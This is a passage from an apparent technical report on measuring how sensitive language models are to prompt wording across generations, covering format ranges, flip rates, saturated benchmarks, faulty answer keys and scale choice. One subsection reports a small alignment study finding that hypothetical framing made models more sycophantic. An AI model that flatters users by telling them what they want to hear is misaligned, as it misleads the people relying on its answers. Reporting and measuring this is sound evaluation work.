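Removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" in the prompt raised one Llama 2 model's accuracy from 4.3 to 82.6 percent on a task with four possible answers. Since 4.3 percent is far below what random guessing would normally give, the colons probably made the model favor one rare category. For most models, Sclar and colleagues counted the most probable valid answer as the model's response, a kind of scoring that Hua and colleagues later found to exaggerate sensitivity.

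With ten random formats per task, the median range was 7.5 points. Sclar and colleagues call this a lower bound and estimate that using 20 formats would widen the range by at least 5 points on 17 percent of tasks. When they searched 320 formats, the largest range for Llama-2-70B was 87.6 points, well above the often-quoted 76. GPT-3.5's median range over 320 formats was 6.4 points, which suggests much less sensitivity than a range of 7.5 over ten. On average, 320 normally distributed values span about 5.8 standard deviations and ten span 3.1, so the standard deviations are roughly 1.1 and 2.4 points. This conversion is rough, because the accuracies weren't always normally distributed and GPT-3.5 was scored differently.

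Some of the range in accuracy across formats would exist even if no format were better than another. At 50 percent accuracy and a within-item correlation of 0.5, independent flips on 1,000 items give each format's accuracy a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.25/1,000) = 1.1 points, so the best and worst of ten formats would differ by about 3.4 points on average.

### Unreadable answers in the Format Sensitivity Index

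A small set of prompts can produce huge ranges too if it includes a format that the scorer often can't read. Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, tested four open models on seven question-answering tasks, with 200 questions per task and five runs per question. Each question came in five output formats:

- the answer alone,
- JSON, a strict data format with one field for the answer,
- labeled lines,
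- labeled lines between explicit start and end markers, and
- reasoning followed by a final answer.

The Format Sensitivity Index is the highest accuracy minus the lowest across the five formats, averaged here over the tasks. Mehta also calculated the range across formats in the share of replies from which the scorer could extract an answer. In a regression over all 140 combinations of model, task and format, each additional percentage point in this share was associated with 0.819 points of accuracy. The fourth column, calculated for this report, multiplies the range in the share by 0.819.

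| Model | Accuracy range | Range in readable output | Accuracy range expected from unreadable output | Normalized index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 76.3 points | 96.9 points | 79.4 points | 2.37 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55.4 | 74.3 | 60.9 | 0.93 |
| Mistral 7B | 22.1 | 28.4 | 23.3 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 2.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.04 |

Unreadable output is enough to explain the ranges of the first three models. In the JSON format, Phi-4 began 85.3 percent of its replies with a code fence, a marker for displaying computer code, although the prompt forbade such markup. The scorer could read only 2.8 percent of its replies, and accuracy was 0.7 percent. Mehta also limited replies to 24 tokens, so a model that followed the instruction to reason first would often have reached the limit before answering.

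Run-to-run noise could explain Qwen's range. Each of its accuracies was measured on 1,000 replies. If its accuracy was about 75 percent, Wang's rule of thumb gives a noise variance of 0.094 per reply, so each measured accuracy has a standard deviation of √(0.094/1,000) = 1.0 percentage points. Five such accuracies would typically span 2.3 points, and the observed range was 2.4. Mehta found that models differ by a factor of more than 30, but that comparison is between formatting failures and what may be only noise.

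One might expect Phi-4's range to collapse without the JSON format, but the published averages rule this out.

1. The normalized index is the range divided by the average accuracy over the five formats. Phi-4's average accuracy was therefore about 0.763/2.37 = 0.32, and its five accuracies add up to about 1.61.
2. JSON contributes 0.01 and the best format about 0.77.
3. The other three formats must average about (1.61 − 0.77 − 0.01)/3 = 0.28.
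4. Without JSON, the lowest accuracy is therefore at most 28 percent, and the range is still at least 77 − 28 = 49 points.

Phi-4 must have had trouble with most of the formats, but a single bad format could explain Gemma's results. Four formats at 71 percent and one at 16 percent would reproduce both Gemma's range and its normalized index, and removing the bad format would then leave almost no range.

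The normalized index, which divides the range by average accuracy, also exaggerates the difference between these two models. Phi-4's range is 1.4 times Gemma's, but its normalized index is 2.6 times as high, because unreadable replies both increase the range and reduce average accuracy. When accuracy is near 100 percent, dividing by it changes almost nothing, so the index does not remove the ceiling effect.

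Mehta recommends publishing the share of readable replies along with accuracy, which would make these problems visible. The results mainly show that Phi-4 handled these formats badly, but because it is the newest of the four models, a comparison by release date would make it look as if models are becoming much more sensitive.

### Estimating the whole distribution

The gap between two percentiles is a better summary than the range because it doesn't automatically grow with the number of prompts. For normally distributed accuracies, the 5th and 95th percentiles are 3.3 standard deviations apart in the population, whether testers sample 20 prompts or 1,000. Estimating percentiles normally takes many prompts, but Maia Polo and colleagues' PromptEval method makes this practical.

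An average MMLU subject has about 246 questions, so 100 templates give 24,600 possible results. In their cheapest test, Maia Polo and colleagues used only 200 of these, or two per template. Simple averages would be useless, because a template with two results can only score 0, 50 or 100 percent. PromptEval instead combines information across templates:

1. It picks pairs of templates and questions so that each template and each question appears about equally often.
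2. It fits the Rasch model described earlier to these results. Versions that also used features of the template's text, such as colons and line breaks, generally did better.
3. For each template, it uses the observed results where they exist and the predicted chances of success everywhere else. If λ is the share of questions tested, the estimate is λ × observed average + (1 − λ) × average prediction.
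4. It sorts the 100 estimates to obtain the distribution and its percentiles.

With 200 results, this usually gave an accurate median. The 5th and 95th percentiles needed more data, but two to four times as much as testing a single prompt takes was enough for good estimates on the benchmarks tested.

PromptEval estimates accuracies rather than flips. Its 200 results average less than one for each of the 246 questions, so they can't show whether a model answers the same question consistently. It also takes the set of prompts as given, and Maia Polo and colleagues acknowledge that how to choose the set is an open question. In an experiment that used a model as judge, they had ChatGPT write 10,000 versions of the judge's instructions and kept 100 that weren't too similar. The ranking of the four models under test changed in 36 percent of these versions. Removing near-duplicates is sensible,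 but it makes the set more varied than a random sample and may have raised this figure.

### How many prompts are enough?

Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025), in *ReliableEval*, propose a way to find how many prompts a test needs. They consider a sample large enough if its mean and variance both have at least a 90 percent chance of being within 0.01 of the true values, with accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1. To find that size, they run a reference model on 100 random variations of the prompts, draw smaller samples from the results, and compare each sample's mean and variance with those of the full 100.

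Researchers have found that the number of prompts needed to estimate mean accuracy depends on both the model and the benchmark, as simple statistics would predict. To estimate it to within 1 point with 90 percent confidence, testers need about (1.645 × *s*)² prompts, where *s* is the standard deviation across prompts in points. That is 3 prompts when *s* is 1 point, 11 when it is 2 points and 68 when it is 5 points.

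Comparing samples with a reference set of only 100 variations underestimates how many prompts are needed when that number is large, because a sample of 50 already contains half of the reference results. With a standard deviation of 5 points, the comparison would suggest about 41 prompts instead of 68.

The method is also much better suited to measuring accuracy than sensitivity. A standard deviation of 5 points corresponds to a variance of 0.05² = 0.0025, so even an estimate of zero would be within 0.01 of the true variance. A sample can therefore pass the test and still provide almost no information about a model's sensitivity.

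Measuring sensitivity takes more prompts than Lior and colleagues' margin implies. For *K* prompts with normally distributed accuracies, the typical relative error of the standard deviation is about 1/√(2(*K* − 1)), so reducing it to 10 percent takes 51 prompts. In Kishore's example with four prompts and simulated ratings from 0 to 5, the 95 percent interval for the variance due to prompts ran from 0.016 to 0.996, or a standard deviation between 0.13 and 1.0.

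### Rewording alignment evaluations

With too few prompts and repeats, researchers also learn less about which kinds of rewording matter most. In mid-2026, a small team on an AI safety training course spent five days studying this question in alignment evaluations, which look for undesirable behavior rather than wrong answers. They tested 14 models of widely varying ability on 26 kinds of rewording, from typos and formatting to changes of tone, and measured honesty, attempts at persuasion and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

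The study found no clear support for its hypotheses that deeper prompt changes matter more than superficial ones and that more capable models are less affected. The only rewording with a consistent effect was presenting a request as hypothetical, which made models more sycophantic, especially the less capable ones.

That exception is hard to interpret. A hypothetical request is arguably a different request, so a different reply may be appropriate. The relation with ability came largely from a few weak Llama models. Many scores were also close to 0 or 1, so a floor effect could have made the better models look more stable.

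The experiment could have detected only large effects. The honesty and persuasion tests each used two original prompts, with four runs of each reworded version. Two prompts with four runs each give eight yes-or-no results, which have a standard error of up to √(0.25/8) ≈ 18 percentage points. On sycophancy, however, rewording changed almost every model's score more than repeating the same prompt did, which suggests that wording affects different models differently.

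### Prompt sets that favor one generation

If different models are sensitive to different wordings, a fixed set of prompts can favor some models by accident. This especially affects comparisons over time, because both prompts and training methods have changed.

Requests for step-by-step reasoning can create a false trend. Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, tested six models on seven benchmarks with five prompting methods. Two methods asked for an answer directly, and three asked for reasoning first. The table shows the ranges of the models' average accuracies, calculated from the paper's results.

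| Model | Range over all five methods | Range over the three with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| o3 Mini | 2.3 points | 0.4 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4.8 | 0.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4o | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.0 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 12.6 | 1.4 |

o3 Mini looks about twice as stable as Claude 3.7 Sonnet across all five methods, but the two are practically equal across the three that ask for reasoning. Using three methods instead of five would normally shrink a range by only about 27 percent, so most of the change must have another cause. The likely cause is that o3 Mini reasons before answering whether or not the prompt asks it to, while the other models ran without built-in reasoning. Many newer models also reason by default, so a set of prompts in which only some ask for reasoning will make the newer generation look less sensitive to wording.

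Old templates can also introduce bias. Liu and Chu (2026) reused 12 templates from Zhuo and colleagues (2024). Reusing templates makes results easier to compare across studies, but templates that suited older models may not suit newer ones. Even Llama-2-13B and Llama-2-70B, from the same family, often did better with different formats. Sclar and colleagues found that when one of the two led by at least 2 points under one format, there was a 14 percent chance that the other would lead by at least 2 points under a different format.

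Developers now train models on varied prompts, which can favor newer models in sensitivity tests. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Prompt Sensitivity* describes a system that writes hundreds of introductory instructions with different tones, levels of detail and answer formats, and adds them to training data. The resulting robustness helps users who write similar prompts. But if the test prompts also resemble the training prompts, good results don't show that a model will handle unfamiliar wording equally well.

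Many researchers now have a language model write the paraphrases, because writing thousands by hand is impractical. The paraphrases may then share that model's habits. This doesn't always help related models. In *Brittlebench*, paraphrases by OpenAI's GPT-4o hurt OpenAI's GPT-5 more than any other model. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) avoids automatic paraphrasing by combining alternative versions of a prompt's parts in two different orders, which gives 54 variants. Because these variants share much of their text, they provide less independent evidence about wording than 54 separately written prompts would.

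Searching for each model's best or worst prompt separately adds another bias, because the search also picks out lucky and unlucky results. If five prompts work equally well, the best score will still be about 1.2 standard deviations of the noise above the average. In the experiment by Aali and colleagues, o3 Mini led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 77.1 to 76.3 percent on MMLU-Pro with the standard prompt, but Claude led by 80.6 to 78.4 percent when each model got its best method. They picked the best methods using the same test scores, so luck may have contributed to the reversal.

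Accuracy under the worst wording of each question depends even more on the number of prompts. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark, RobustAlpacaEval, on which even strong models did much worse under their worst prompts. For a language model with 90 percent accuracy and a within-item correlation of 0.5, the constant-correlation model used earlier predicts that it will answer 79 percent of questions correctly under every prompt when there are five prompts, and 74 percent when there are ten.

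### What a fair prompt set needs

Before seeing any results, researchers should decide whose prompts they want to represent. Hurried phone users, programmers and professional testers write differently, so the prompt set should contain each kind of wording about as often as the chosen group uses it. Lior and colleagues treat all meaning-preserving variations as equally likely. This is a convenient starting point, but it doesn't describe how real users write.

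People should check that every prompt variant still asks for the same answer. Kishore recommends that two experts confirm this before data collection starts. Changes to the answer format or the amount of reasoning belong in separate experiments with separate results, because a single average would mix formatting failures with the effects of wording.

Within these limits, the wordings should be a random sample, because testers can't reliably pick a representative set by eye. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) classified 50 judge prompts by features such as length, sentence structure and verb choice, and none of these predicted how well different models' judgments agreed. Small format changes have similarly unpredictable effects. When Sclar and colleagues changed one detail and then another, accuracy moved in the same direction both times in about a third of cases, as often as expected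 by chance.

The wordings should also come from several sources, including people and models from different developers, and some should be new and unpublished. If a newer model is less prompt-sensitive than an older one on well-known templates but not on new ones, familiarity with the well-known templates is a likely explanation.

Every model should get the same prompts. Kishore suggests using six to ten checked paraphrases. That many is useful for averaging out the effect of wording, but it leaves a typical error of 24 to 32 percent in the standard deviation across paraphrases, so a comparison of sensitivity needs closer to 50 paraphrases. To measure the worst case, researchers should give each model the same search budget and then retest its worst prompt on questions they didn't use in the search.

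## Brittleness that saturated benchmarks cannot show

A carefully chosen set of prompts is of little use if the questions are too easy. When models answer nearly every question correctly, they fail so rarely that a real difference in sensitivity is hard to detect, and a few faulty questions can distort the results.

### How many benchmarks are saturated

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 widely used text benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when its leading models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score observed. Their index of saturation works as follows:

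1. Take the best score, *s*₁, the fifth-best score, *s*₅, and the number of test items, *n*.
2. Estimate the standard error of the gap between the scores as √{[*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)]/√*n*}. The usual formula divides by *n*, but they use √*n* so that very large benchmarks don't dominate the analysis.
3. Divide the gap by its standard error to get *R*.
4. The index is e^(−*R*²). It is 1 if the top five models tie and approaches 0 as the gap grows.

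On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the top five models scored between 98.2 and 99.2 percent. The standard error is 3.4 points, so *R* is 0.30 and the index is 0.92.

Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which Akhtar and colleagues call high, and 14 of those reached 0.9. Age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation, which was higher in older and smaller benchmarks. Asking for open-ended answers instead of multiple choice made no clear difference. Neither did keeping the test questions private, although only four benchmarks did so.

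The count of 29 depends heavily on using √*n*. With *n* instead, the standard error for MATH-500 would be 0.7 points and the index 0.14, which counts as low. When Akhtar and colleagues made this change for all 60 benchmarks, only 18 percent stayed in the same category, though the ranking of the benchmarks remained similar. The effect of size is also partly built into the index, because a larger *n* lowers it.

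Researchers can sometimes still measure prompt sensitivity on a benchmark that is too saturated in this sense to rank the best models. LiveBench, a regularly updated mix of tasks, has a saturation index of 0.99, but its leading models score only about 79 percent. At that accuracy, *A*(1 − *A*) is 0.166, compared with 0.014 for the average of the top five on MATH-500. If the within-item correlation is the same, about 12 times as many items will flip on LiveBench.

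### What zero failures can prove

Suppose that a model's results don't flip on any of 100 items when the wording changes. It is tempting to take this as confirmation that mastered tasks are stable. But if the true flip rate is *p* and the items are independent, the chance of seeing no flips is (1 − *p*)^100. That is 37 percent for a flip rate of 1 percent and 13 percent for a rate of 2 percent. It falls to 5 percent only when

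*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) = 0.0295.

A perfect result on 100 items is therefore compatible with a flip rate of almost 3 percent. For *N* items, the limit is roughly 3/*N*, which is 0.6 percent for 500 items. Testing more wordings doesn't replace testing more items. Twelve prompts on 100 items give 1,200 answers, but even if 3 percent of similar items are sensitive to those prompts, the sample could contain no sensitive items.

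Comparing two models takes far more items. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between flip rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ at the usual 5 percent significance level, each model needs about

*N* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]/(*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

For rates of 1 and 2 percent, this is 7.85 × (0.0099 + 0.0196)/0.0001, or about 2,300 items. Giving both models the same items reduces the number needed if they tend to flip on the same ones. In the best case, where every item that flips for the steadier model also flips for the other, about 780 items are enough, which is still more than the 500 in MATH-500.

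A harder test needs far fewer items. At 97 percent accuracy, flip rates of 1 and 2 percent mean that the prompt accounts for 17 and 34 percent of the variance. At 70 percent accuracy, the same shares produce flip rates of 7.2 and 14.4 percent, so the formula gives about 290 items instead of 2,300.

But even a difficult benchmark can't measure prompt sensitivity well with a tiny sample. *INDUCTION* (2026), a benchmark of concept learning in formal logic, renamed the symbols in 30 problems in a pilot test, using names such as "Foo" for "P". GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 66.7 to 73.3 percent and Gemini 3's fell from 40.0 to 33.3 percent, each a net change of two problems. With a within-item correlation of 0.5, about six of GPT-5.2's results would flip between correct and incorrect, and the net change would typically be two or three. The pilot makes a collapse under renaming unlikely, as the paper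 concludes, but it can't distinguish a fairly stable model from a quite sensitive one.

### Wrong answer keys

On an easy test, a few wrong answer keys can greatly distort the share of variance attributed to prompt wording. Suppose a model scores 97 percent, but 2 percent of the items are mislabeled and the model is marked wrong on them under every wording.

1. The total variance is 0.97 × 0.03 = 0.0291.
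2. The mislabeled items never flip, so they add nothing to the prompt part of the variance.
3. Accuracy on the other 98 percent of items is 0.97/0.98 = 98.98 percent. If these items are all equally hard, they contribute 0.98 × 0.9898 × 0.0102 = 0.0099 to the prompt part.
4. The prompt share is 0.0099/0.0291 = 0.34.

If testers remove the mislabeled items, the remaining items don't differ in difficulty and the prompt share is close to 1. The mislabeled items made difficulty seem to account for two thirds of the variance, even though all of the model's genuine errors depended on the wording.

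In general, mislabeled items of this kind multiply the prompt share by the error rate on sound items divided by the overall error rate, which here is 1.02/3 = 0.34. The table applies this rule to models with a true prompt share of 0.5, on a test with 2 percent mislabeled items.

| Reported accuracy | Accuracy on sound items | Measured prompt share |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 61.2% | 0.48 |
| 80% | 81.6% | 0.46 |
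| 90% | 91.8% | 0.41 |
| 95% | 96.9% | 0.31 |
| 97% | 99.0% | 0.17 |

A researcher who corrected for accuracy would still conclude that sensitivity had fallen by almost two thirds. Wrong answer keys barely affect the raw flip rate, since mislabeling 2 percent of items lowers it by only 2 percent of its value, but the raw rate has the ceiling effect that the correction was supposed to remove.

Real benchmarks contain enough faulty questions for this to matter. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, cleaned samples from 15 popular benchmarks. They gave each question to several leading models, inspected every question that at least one model got wrong, and corrected the answer or removed the question if it was faulty. This method misses faulty questions where every model's answer matches the key, so there may be more faulty questions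 than they found.

One of the 15 was GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Of 300 questions, Vendrow and colleagues removed 26 and corrected the answer to one, or 9 percent, though their introduction gives 5 percent. The cleaning reduced the average number of errors per model from 10.1 to 5.2. Average accuracy before the cleaning was therefore 96.6 percent, and faulty questions had lowered it by about 1.6 points, which is close to the invented example. If those errors occurred under every wording, the measured prompt share would be about half its true value.

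But many faulty questions don't behave like questions with wrong answer keys. The average model made only about five errors on the 27 faulty questions, so it usually gave the expected answer. One of the removed questions mentions ten cattle stalls and later "the twenty stalls". A model might resolve the contradiction differently when someone rewords the question, which would add flips. Cleaning a benchmark can therefore raise or lower the prompt share, so testers should calculate it before and after cleaning.

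Not all of the remaining errors are noise. All 24 models that Vendrow and colleagues tested made at least one mistake on the cleaned GSM8K questions. These models date from early 2025 or before, so current ones may do better, but the result shows that a benchmark can look saturated while genuine failures remain.

### What GSM-Symbolic changed

A well-known claim that language models are brittle also comes from tests based on GSM8K. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with replaceable names and numbers, made 50 versions of each, and tested 25 models. Only some of their changes concern wording.

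| Change | Same correct answer? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New names | yes | Scores stayed closest to those on the original problems |
| New numbers | usually no | Scores fell more |
| More steps in the problem | no | Scores fell further and varied more |
| An irrelevant clause that looks relevant | yes | Scores fell by up to 65 percent |

Changing the names comes closest to a prompt variant as defined here. New numbers can make the arithmetic harder, and extra steps do make the problem harder. An irrelevant clause leaves the answer unchanged but requires the model to work out which information to ignore, so the 65 percent figure is evidence about distraction rather than rewording.

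Mirzadeh and colleagues also stress how much scores varied among the 50 versions of the test. For Gemma 2 9B, the gap between the best and worst was more than 12 points. But each version had only 100 problems. At 80 percent accuracy and a within-item correlation of 0.5, independent flips would give a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.16/100) = 2.8 points. Fifty values typically span 4.5 standard deviations, or about 13 points, so independent flips are enough to explain the gap. Scores also varied more on longer problems, as we would expect when accuracy falls from a high level toward 50 percent.

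The average drop from the original problems to the new versions could mean that models had memorized the originals. Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the originals than their average on the new versions, often by more than one standard deviation. For some models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, the drop was negligible. But the 21 results aren't independent, because all the models answered the same 100 original problems. If those were slightly easier than the new versions, nearly every model would show a drop.

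### What remains in later tests

The original problems were probably slightly easier. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) repeated the main experiment with 20 of the open models and found that the new versions contained systematically larger numbers than the originals. Their statistical model gave each template its own difficulty, so that 50 versions of one problem would not count as 50 independent problems.

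Only eight of the 20 models then showed a statistically significant change. In four of these, the size of the numbers accounted for the significance. In five of the eight, the effect lost significance under all four alternative prompt formats, two of which had the model write a short program instead of doing the arithmetic itself.

These results rule out the claim that all the models failed, but they don't show that the other 12 were unaffected. Each of the 100 original problems supplies only one result, so chance affects the score on them. At 85 percent accuracy and a within-item correlation of 0.5, chance gives that score a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, so a true drop of 3 points would usually go undetected. Długosz and colleagues also left out OpenAI's models and the versions with added clauses.

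A second study, *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026), tests somewhat newer models and separates different kinds of change. Golsefid expanded the same 100 problems into 4,473 tests and gave them to o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and the small open model Phi-4-mini. Some tests paraphrased the problem, added typing errors or changed the layout. Others added irrelevant material or conflicting instructions, or made the problem impossible to answer. Each kind of change had five levels of severity. For most kinds, Golsefid assigned the level by measuring how much of the text had changed, since a generator asked for a severe change may produce a mild one.

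The stronger models handled paraphrases, typing errors and layout changes well. GPT-4o mini had trouble with extra context that Gemini 2.5 Flash ignored. All four models failed under conflicting instructions and tended to calculate an answer when a problem had an impossible premise.

"Failed" has a specific meaning here. Golsefid defines a model's collapse point as the first level at which its accuracy falls below 80 percent of its accuracy on the unchanged problems. The rule is meant to make models of different ability comparable, but it favors accurate ones:

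- A model that starts at 95 percent collapses below 76 percent, a loss of 1.79 in log-odds.
- A model that starts at 60 percent collapses below 48 percent, a loss of 0.49.

The stronger model can thus react more than three times as much to paraphrasing before it counts as collapsed. Passing this test rules out large losses from paraphrasing, but a model that passes could still flip its answer on one problem in 30.

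The 2024 result therefore still holds mostly for problems that are harder, misleading or unanswerable. Later evidence suggests that changing only the wording has small effects on the total scores of good models. That evidence doesn't show how often individual answers flip, and even o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash are well behind the best models of late 2026.

### Making an easy test harder

Researchers can reveal prompt sensitivity on a saturated benchmark by making its problems harder. They can add steps to templated problems, as Mirzadeh and colleagues did, and then compare several wordings of each longer problem. The added steps make errors more common, and answers that flip between wordings show how the model reacts to phrasing. Comparing the long problem with the short one would mix the effects of difficulty and phrasing.

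Adding typing errors or distracting text is easier, but the results are harder to interpret. If every model gets equally damaged text, the better models will stay closer to the ceiling. If researchers increase the damage until all models score 70 percent, the better models will get more heavily damaged text, and their answers may flip because of the damage rather than the wording. Heavy damage can also remove information needed for the answer, so that the model fails the question under every wording, as it would if the answer key were wrong.

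Researchers can also build new questions around a rare failure. Vendrow and colleagues noticed that a June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which made only five errors on the 274 cleaned GSM8K questions, sometimes rounded up the result of a division that was already a whole number. When they generated similar problems whose answers were prime numbers, the model made this mistake 20 percent of the time. The same approach would work for wording. If rewording a question changes the model's answer once, researchers could write a few hundred similar questions to see whether the change was an accident. The original question shouldn't count toward the result, because researchers chose it for having failed.

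### Measuring changes in probability

Graded measures can detect a reaction to wording even when no answer changes. The index introduced in *POSIX* compares how probable a model finds the same reply under different prompts. Suppose that prompts *x*₁ to *x*ₙ ask the same thing and produce the replies *y*₁ to *y*ₙ. For every pair of prompts, the index takes

|log[*P*(*y*ⱼ | *x*ᵢ)/*P*(*y*ⱼ | *x*ⱼ)]|/(number of tokens in *y*ⱼ),

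and averages it over all pairs and then over all questions. It is zero if each reply is equally probable under every prompt. Since the formula doesn't use the correct answer, wrong answer keys have no effect on it.

The study tested eight open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using 20 versions of each question with spelling errors, 20 with different templates and 20 paraphrases. Templates had by far the largest effect on MMLU, while paraphrases usually mattered most for open-ended requests. Adding one worked example to the prompt reduced Mistral 7B's sensitivity index for MMLU templates from 1.22 to 0.20. Larger models and those trained to follow instructions weren't consistently less sensitive.

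This index does not depend directly on accuracy, but it does depend on confidence. When a model is almost certain and its answer stays the same, the index, like Liu and Chu's measure, barely responds to a shift in log-odds. When the answer changes, higher confidence raises the index. For a one-token answer, a fall in probability from 0.55 to 0.45 adds 0.2, but a fall from 0.99 to 0.01 adds 4.6. A confident model can therefore score near zero on most questions and very high on a few. Newer models tend to be both more accurate and more confident, so comparisons between generations need to report questions where the answer changes separately from those where it stays the same.

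Dividing by the number of tokens also lets predictable filler in long replies dilute a change in the one token that matters, and this would be severe for models that reason at length. The index requires access to token probabilities, and the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of prompts, so the original question and 20 variants require 21 × 20 = 420 comparisons per question.

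### Measuring changes in how words combine

The measure by Qin and colleagues starts from the log-odds of the correct token, so it avoids the compression near 100 percent. It splits these log-odds into the contributions of individual words and combinations of words, called *interactions*. In "He is a green hand", where "green hand" means a beginner, the interaction between the two words is

*v*(both) − *v*(only "green") − *v*(only "hand") + *v*(neither),

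where *v* is the log-odds when the model sees only the stated words of the pair and a placeholder hides the rest of the sentence. Larger combinations follow the same pattern of alternating signs.

The researchers changed small details of the prompt template, such as capital letters and colons, and compared the interactions among the words of the question. For each important interaction, they divided the size of the change by the average of the interaction's absolute values under the two templates. The result is 0 if the interaction stays the same and 2 if it changes sign. Averages for the 50 open models ranged from 1.27 to 1.75. Even the lowest average is equivalent to every important interaction shrinking to 22 percent of its original size.

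In the example cases, 60 to 80 percent of the important interactions were unstable even when the answer stayed the same, meaning that they changed sign, more than doubled, or shrank by more than half. It isn't clear that this is hidden brittleness. The changes may cancel out, so that the user never notices them. The arithmetic also magnifies small disturbances. An interaction of ten words combines 2^10 = 1,024 values of *v*, so if each value shifts slightly and independently, the interaction typically shifts √1,024 = 32 times as much. This could partly explain why Qin and colleagues found that the largest combinations were the least stable.

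Models with lower scores on this measure gave more consistent answers, which suggests that the measure is meaningful. But consistency also rises with accuracy, so a convincing test would compare models of equal accuracy. Errors in the answer key also remain a problem, because the calculation uses the probability of the token that the key marks as correct.

The scores of similarly sized models show no steady improvement between generations. The table gives their results on ARC.

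| Older model | Newer model | Interaction-based sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 1.69 → 1.47 |
| Qwen2 7B Instruct | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 1.37 → 1.57 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Qwen3 8B Instruct | 1.57 → 1.50 |
| OLMo 7B Instruct | OLMo 2 7B Instruct | 1.59 → 1.63 |

Whether the newer Llama model is more or less sensitive to formatting than Llama 2 depends on which of the two graded measures is used. In the *POSIX* experiments, sensitivity to MMLU templates rose from 0.81 for the Llama 2 model to 1.05 for its successor, while sensitivity to paraphrases stayed at about 0.13. The two measures were applied to different benchmarks and templates, so the results don't directly contradict each other.

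The interaction-based measure is practical only for short questions because it needs a result for every combination of visible and hidden words. That means 4,096 results for a 12-word question and about a million for a 20-word one. For longer texts, Qin and colleagues merged words into phrases and kept unimportant ones always visible.

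## How to compare sensitivity across model generations

When two models differ in accuracy, the choice of correction for that difference can decide which one looks more sensitive, even with well-chosen prompts and difficult questions. Suppose an older model averages 80 percent accuracy across prompts, with a standard deviation (SD) of 3 points, and a newer one averages 97 percent, with an SD of 0.6 points. Both answered the same 1,000 items under the same prompts, and the testers have already subtracted run-to-run noise. The table expresses the two SDs on five scales, where *A* is accuracy.

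| Scale | Older model | Newer model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 3.0 | 0.6 | −80% |
| SD/√(*A*(1 − *A*)) | 0.075 | 0.035 | −53% |
| Probits | 0.107 | 0.088 | −18% |
| Log-odds, SD/(*A*(1 − *A*)) | 0.188 | 0.206 | +10% |
| Relative to the error rate, SD/(1 − *A*) | 0.15 | 0.20 | +33% |

A probit is the point on a standard bell curve where the area to the left equals the model's accuracy. It is 0.84 for 80 percent accuracy and 1.88 for 97 percent, and like log-odds it has no upper limit. Dividing a small spread in accuracy by the height of the curve at that point converts the spread to probits. The height is 0.280 at 80 percent and 0.068 at 97 percent.

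Depending on the scale, the newer model's sensitivity ranges from a fifth of the older model's to a third higher than the older model's. Even probits and log-odds, which are almost interchangeable at moderate accuracy, give opposite directions for the change.

### Flips per user and indifference to wording

Some of this disagreement disappears once researchers specify their question. One such question is how often rewording a request changes the result a user sees. If two typical prompts disagree on 16 percent of test items for the older model and 2.9 percent for the newer one, a user who rewords 100 similar questions will see about 16 results change with the older model and about three with the newer one. These raw rates fully answer the question, and correcting them for accuracy would hide the improvement.

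Flip rates need to be normalized to show whether the newer model is less sensitive to wording than its accuracy implies. Dividing each flip rate by 2*A*(1 − *A*), where *A* is the model's accuracy, gives a prompt share of variance of 0.16/0.32 = 0.5 for the older model and 0.029/0.058 = 0.5 for the newer one, so sensitivity has not changed by this measure.

In the same figures, half of the flips between two equally good prompts go from wrong to right. For the older model that is 8 of every 20 failures, so rewording a failed question works 40 percent of the time. For the newer model it is about 1.5 of every 3 failures, or 48 percent. Users of the newer model see far fewer failures, but when they do see one, rewording the question is at least as likely to help.

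### Why the results don't determine the scale

Psychologists met the same difficulty in memory research. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, imagined an experiment in which people recall less after 20 seconds than after 5, and correct answers drop more in one condition than in the other. Whether people forget faster in that condition depends on how the quality of a memory relates to the probability of a correct answer. Loftus drew four steadily rising curves that could link the two. For the same recall scores, two of the curves imply faster forgetting in that condition, one implies equally fast forgetting in both, and one implies slower forgetting in that condition.

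Such a result is an *interaction*, meaning that the effect of one variable depends on another. The claim that wording affects an older model more than a newer one is also an interaction, with prompts in place of delays. In *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, Rohrer and Arslan call interactions removable if they appear or disappear depending on the scale used, and warn about bounded scales with ceiling effects in particular.

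Loftus shows that if researchers know only that accuracy rises with ability, they can trust an interaction only when the lines cross or touch. Suppose an older model scores 60 percent under one prompt and 90 under another, while a newer model scores 75 and 80. The older model's range encloses the newer model's, so the older model is more sensitive to the prompt on any scale that keeps the scores in the same order. If the models instead average 80 and 97 percent with small spreads, their ranges don't overlap, and no amount of data from these two models can show that one is more sensitive on every such scale.

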